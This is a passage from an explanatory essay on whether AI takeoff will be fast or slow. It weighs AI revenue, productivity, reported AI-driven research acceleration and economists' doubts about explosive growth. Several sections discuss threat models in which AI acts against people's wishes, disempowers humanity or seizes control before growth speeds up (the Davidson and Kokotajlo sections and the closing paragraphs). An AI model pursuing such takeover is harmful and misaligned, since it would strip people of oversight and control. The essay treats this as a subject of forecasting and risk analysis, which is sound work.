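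The two readings give different answers when revenue grows quickly. Revenue went from roughly $1 billion to $130 billion in only about three years. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, followed at once by a fast takeoff, would have expected a 73% chance of getting through those three years without AGI. The evidence from that period then favors a slow takeoff by only 1.4 to 1. With a 30% chance each year, the ratio would be 2.9 to 1. On this reading, high revenue is weaker evidence when growth is rapid, because AGI had less time to arrive at each revenue level.

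Christiano thought very short timelines were the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. If AGI is only a few years away, weaker AI may not have time to make an enormous economic impact, even if nothing else limits it. People with such views can also forecast high revenue. The AI 2027 scenario depicts AI companies earning vast sums. Yet in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's forecasters gave median estimates of about one year and two years for the takeoff to superintelligence, which leaves little room for a four-year doubling of world output. Revenue of $130 billion gives them almost no reason to change their minds.

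### Evidence that only points one way

Christiano admitted that revenue can never count in favor of a fast takeoff before the takeoff happens. He compared the dispute to one between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a known time, and Bob, who thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment before then. Every uneventful day makes Bob's view less likely. The odds favor Alice by 2 to 1 halfway through the period and by 10 to 1 nine-tenths of the way through. But an early end would prove Alice completely wrong.

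This test is fair because the possible changes in belief average out to zero. Suppose someone starts at 50% for a fast takeoff and uses Christiano's range. They should see a one in three chance that a fast takeoff happens before revenue reaches $100 billion, which would raise their belief to 100%. Otherwise, it should fall to 25%. Weighted by likelihood, the average is still 50%. People who believe in a fast takeoff should therefore expect their confidence to fall gradually as revenue grows, then jump to 100% when the takeoff happens.

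Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff to kill everyone, so people who survive long enough to do this calculation will always find that it favors Christiano, even if Yudkowsky's view is correct. The calculation is still sound, because their survival to this point was less likely under his view. But this selection effect is a good reason to look for evidence that could have favored either view.

Revenue can count for or against the view that AI is overrated. Christiano thought in 2023 that the rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if deep learning was going to transform the world, and about 25% likely if it wasn't. That 4 to 1 ratio would raise someone's probability of transformation from 25% to 57%, and he said his own had risen from 25% to 50%. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* also argues that revenue growth is the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share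 of the economy within a decade. It adds that talk of hype is more convincing about valuations than about what people pay to use AI every day. This is a strong argument against the view that AI doesn't work, but Yudkowsky never held that view.

### Do small productivity gains count the other way?

AI has so far added perhaps half a percent to American productivity. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because both sides expected total output to move late. Christiano looked at revenue because he thought that, whichever side was right, AI would have a large effect on output only fairly close to explosive growth. If a gradualist would have given productivity gains this small by 2026 an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky 95%, this evidence favors a fast takeoff by about 1.2 to 1. These percentages are illustrative, but it is hard to choose reasonable ones that give a much larger ratio, especially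 since national statistics couldn't yet detect a gain several times as large.

The gap between what AI can do and what it has changed is better evidence for Yudkowsky. He and Christiano bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said that losing might move him from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social obstacles shape AI's effects more than smooth technical progress does. AI reached that standard in 2025, so Christiano lost. A move from 30% to 50% implies evidence that favors a fast takeoff by 2.3 to 1. Combined with the revenue evidence, which favors a slow takeoff by 3.2 to 1, this leaves a slow takeoff ahead by 1.4 to 1. If the revenue range starts at $1 billion, as Byrnes's objection implies, the two pieces of evidence almost exactly cancel.

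The weight that the flat output figures deserve also depends on when explosive growth will begin. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output starts in January 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028. The IMF puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, so the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone confident of explosive growth that soon should already think a slow takeoff very unlikely, however much AI companies earn. Someone who expects it in the 2040s can learn almost nothing from the growth figures for 2026.

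## Could a fast takeoff still follow large AI revenue?

World output could double in a single year, with no four-year doubling before it, even if AI companies were already earning tens of trillions of dollars. Christiano used a simple model to work out when this would happen. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for people:

world output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output, *a*, grows by a factor of *g* every year. Total output goes from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ga* in a year, so it first doubles within a year when *a* reaches 1/(*g* − 2). In the table, human output is today's world product of about $126 trillion.

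| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Never happens | Passes 100% | Slow |
| 3 times | $126 trillion, equal to human output | 98% | Almost exactly on the boundary |
| 5 times | $42 trillion, a third of human output | 33% | Fast |

The exact boundary is 2.97 times a year. If human output also grew by 3% a year, the boundary would rise to about 3.2.

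OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is on the fast side of the boundary. The boundary is about 32% growth a quarter, and even the latest quarter's growth was 47%, which would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year. But the model's outcome depends on how fast AI grows once it is a large part of the economy. Growing fivefold each year would take AI revenue from $130 billion to $42 trillion by the middle of 2030. The four largest data center builders raised their spending by only 84% in the latest year, so to keep growing fivefold, AI companies would soon have to earn far more from each chip.

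In the fivefold case, AI earns far more before the one-year doubling than Yudkowsky thought possible, but the takeoff still counts as fast by Christiano's test. Christiano could therefore be right about AI revenue even if his prediction of a slow takeoff fails.

He has become less confident of winning by this test. When he proposed it, he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. He later raised this to 40–50%, when he guessed that general AI was earning billions of dollars a year. But he put almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, where AI produces about as much as all of humanity before the one-year doubling starts. He gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt jump. The increase therefore mostly reflects where the test draws that boundary, and his view has hardly moved toward Yudkowsky's.

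### When AI still needs people

The additive model assumes that AI can work without people. At present an agent usually needs someone to give it a task and check the result, so AI and people are complements: each is worth more with the other. A standard way to model this, with human work held constant, is

yearly growth factor of world output = *g*^*s*

Here *s* is AI's share in production, meaning that a 1% rise in AI output raises total output by *s*%. Suppose AI output again grows fivefold every year, while *s* rises from 10% to 50% over five years.

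| Year | AI's share | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 3 | 30% | 62% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 124% |

World output quintuples over the first four years, so this takeoff is clearly slow, whereas the additive model with the same AI growth gave a clearly fast one. Christiano expected some complementarity because AI handles short tasks much better than long ones, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow.

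The result depends on *s* rising gradually. If *s* went from 2% one year to 50% the next, growth would jump from 3% to 124%. That could happen if firms gain little until they remove people from a process altogether. For example, if an agent takes one minute to do a job and a person takes 59 to check it, the job becomes 60 times as fast once it no longer needs checking. Christiano accepted that full automation has big advantages of this kind, and some of his critics think these advantages are large enough to make complementarity negligible.

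Christiano also expected that some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they value AI's work on AI itself. Suppose a company employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and AI lets each of them do ten times as much. The extra research would be worth $18 billion a year at human wages, but none of it would appear in sales.

### A prototype nobody is selling

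Yudkowsky's route to a fast takeoff doesn't depend on any of these growth rates. He expected a research prototype to end the world, and expected it to come from a project deliberately trying to build AGI. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he argued that the gap between a prototype and something a company can sell is large, so the best prototypes will be far ahead of anything on the market. The researchers would look for commercial uses, and their breakthrough would seem to have obvious ones, but they wouldn't have time to sell it.

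On this view, an AI industry can earn a great deal from one kind of system while a smaller project outside the main investment builds another kind, so large revenue would not prevent a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky also pointed out that for the world economy to double over four years, someone has to build AI general enough to double it but not general enough to build a much better AI. Companies then have to spread that AI through the economy, and nobody anywhere can develop something more general during those four years. Even if AI with a large economic impact comes first, a better prototype could interrupt the doubling halfway through.

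This is a good argument against treating a four-year doubling as the default, but it doesn't show that the prototype will come from outside the main industry. So far the companies that earn the most from AI have also built many of the strongest systems. They test new models internally before selling them, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that prototypes run ahead of products, but a company with $80 billion in annualized revenue and strong competitors has good reasons to keep the gap short. The prototype probably won't come from elsewhere unless AGI requires a different kind of AI, as Byrnes expects.

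### Fast capability, slow impact

AI's abilities could also improve very quickly while its economic effects lag behind. Davidson, the forecaster who studied how long AI would take to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it, distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. A capabilities takeoff concerns what AI can readily do, meaning the tasks firms could profitably use it for within a year if they made that a priority, while an impact takeoff concerns what people actually use it for.

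In a longer report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing to train as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. With his best-guess inputs, closing that gap would take about 12 years if people did all the work and about five if AI helped. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years. He gave a 25% chance that it would take less than one year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

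He expected deployment to take much longer. Even if AI does what its makers intend, he guessed that it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because new technologies spread slowly, workers resist being replaced, and people will be cautious about handing decisions to AI.

A fast capabilities takeoff followed by ten years of deployment would probably be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Suppose the share of tasks done by AI rises steadily from 20% to 95% over ten years, AI does them almost for free, and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks. World output would complete its first four-year doubling when AI reached 70% of tasks, two years before the first one-year doubling began at 85%. In this model, any steady rise from zero to all tasks that takes more than four years is a slow takeoff.

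Davidson saw two ways AI's impact could come faster. Companies might keep their best AI for their own research and then try to deploy vastly better systems all at once. Or AI might act against people's wishes, and rules and habits would stop limiting it as soon as it could overpower people. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reached $3 trillion a year, and called that number especially shaky. He excluded AI's work on AI research from the $3 trillion, which he equated with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue would have to grow about 23-fold to reach $3 trillion, though AI's impact could reach it sooner because revenue often understates AI's value.

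### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because AI companies can use their own systems for it without waiting for customers. Davidson expected AI research to be automated ahead of other work, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up the research.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, it published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures are in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

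| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. The improvements are large for seven months, but people still choose the research questions and judge the results. In September, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these measures have.

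The most important estimate of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

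The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

If progress really has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

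1. Better models come from more computing and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows as before, speeding up algorithms by a factor of *k* takes *k*² times as much labor, or four to nine times.
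3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labor needed keeps growing. After several months it may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR's first trial with programmers showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. Under the same square rule, computing could also slow progress, because doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement again would take at least another fourfold increase in labor. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

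METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

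If they are right, AGI could arrive when AI is still a tiny part of the economy. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew fivefold again by late 2027, it would reach about $650 billion a year, or 0.5% of world product. That would be an enormous industry, but still far too small for the additive model to produce any doubling.

There are good reasons to doubt the dates. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%, so it was missing something, and they haven't settled on what. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors, and their biggest reason for changing was a report whose key evidence they couldn't see. But the argument for a fast takeoff depends on AI research being fully automated before AI has spread through the rest of the economy, whether or not that happens in 2027, and on current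 evidence research is well ahead. Davidson guessed that AI would be speeding up AI research by 1.3 to 1.8 times when it could readily add $10 trillion a year to the world economy. The estimated speed-up is already 1.7 times, while AI revenue is about a hundredth of that amount.

### The point of no return

Even a superhuman AI researcher might not raise world output for years, because faster AI research doesn't by itself build factories or power stations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thinks this is a reason to stop using output to measure takeoff. He cares more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

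He argues that advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but that each might require different abilities and follow after a different delay. Firms everywhere have to adopt AI and reorganize to raise world output, while an AI only has to neutralize its opponents to take control. So he thinks the point of no return could easily come years before growth speeds up, although it could also come afterward.

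Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend. Growth didn't really take off until around 1850. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to a much faster Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo replied that most of the conquest came before the growth. He warns against relying heavily on this example, which is a loose analogy because the conquests took two centuries and the conquerors were people. But it shows that large shifts in power can happen without a jump in world output.

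Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. He argued that developers can turn AI into products much faster than earlier inventors could, so AI would affect the economy in the months or years before a much better version existed. The rapid growth of AI revenue supports his view of how quickly AI would sell. But AI's small effect on productivity so far supports Kokotajlo more than Christiano, because firms have bought AI much faster than they have reorganized around it.

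If Kokotajlo is right, the questions to ask are whether there are warning signs before the point of no return, whether people understand the risks, whether several groups have powerful AI or only one, how varied the AI systems are, and how strange the world has become. A takeoff could be slow in all these ways without any four-year doubling.

### Why economists doubt double-digit growth

Many economists think economic output is unlikely to take off soon even if AI's abilities do. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI to keep improving explosively, but call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and stress that this isn't a forecast.

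They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Christiano's four-year doubling needs 19% annual growth, but only for four years, so this arithmetic is less of a problem for him than for people who expect such growth to last decades.

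Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. If machines can replace labor, the economy no longer runs short of workers, so adding machines keeps raising output. But they argue that in practice, explosive growth requires five assumptions to all hold. The table's last column gives illustrative examples.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI automates the whole economy quickly | Hospitals and builders take decades to change |
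| People keep spending heavily on what AI produces | They spend more on land, or on services they want from a person |
| Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | People who lose their jobs buy less, so firms don't expand |
| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value | An attack shuts down banks or power grids |
| AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively | Physical experiments still take months |

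The argument for explosive growth makes five assumptions, which aren't independent. AI that made technology grow explosively would probably also produce better robots, which would speed up automation elsewhere. Multiplying the five probabilities, which would give 33% if each were 80%, therefore makes explosive growth look less likely than it is.

Moll and Imas also wrote two months before METR's report, which provides evidence for part of the last assumption. That evidence is about one company's software research, though, and tells us much less about medicine, energy or manufacturing.

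Their second assumption comes from an older idea called Baumol's cost disease. When some work becomes much cheaper, spending shifts toward the work that doesn't, and that work increasingly limits growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that this can keep growth steady even with near-complete automation, and can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the economist Ben Jones made a similar objection in a review of Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the better technologies get, the more people struggle with whatever those technologies can't do.

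Bottlenecks are a strong argument against growth that keeps accelerating, but a weaker one against a takeoff. If AI eventually did 90% of tasks for free and never managed the rest, output could rise at most tenfold. But if that increase took ten years, the economy would grow by an average of 26% a year and double more than three times. The growth rate would depend on how quickly AI took over the 90%.

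If Moll and Imas are right about the next 10 to 15 years, there will be no slow takeoff in that time either. Their argument applies to growth through markets, in which people buy things, firms invest and workers change jobs. It rules out the fast takeoff of the additive model but barely applies to Yudkowsky's, in which an AI builds its own economy and needs no customers. Economists can explain why a company with superhuman AI would struggle to double world output in a year, but that doesn't settle whether an AI could seize control.

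Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033. Output must rise at least 15% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year, so anyone who thinks it has more than a 20% chance should want to take the other side of the bet. One year of 15% growth would still be slower than a four-year doubling requires, and Moll and Imas could lose without either kind of takeoff happening.
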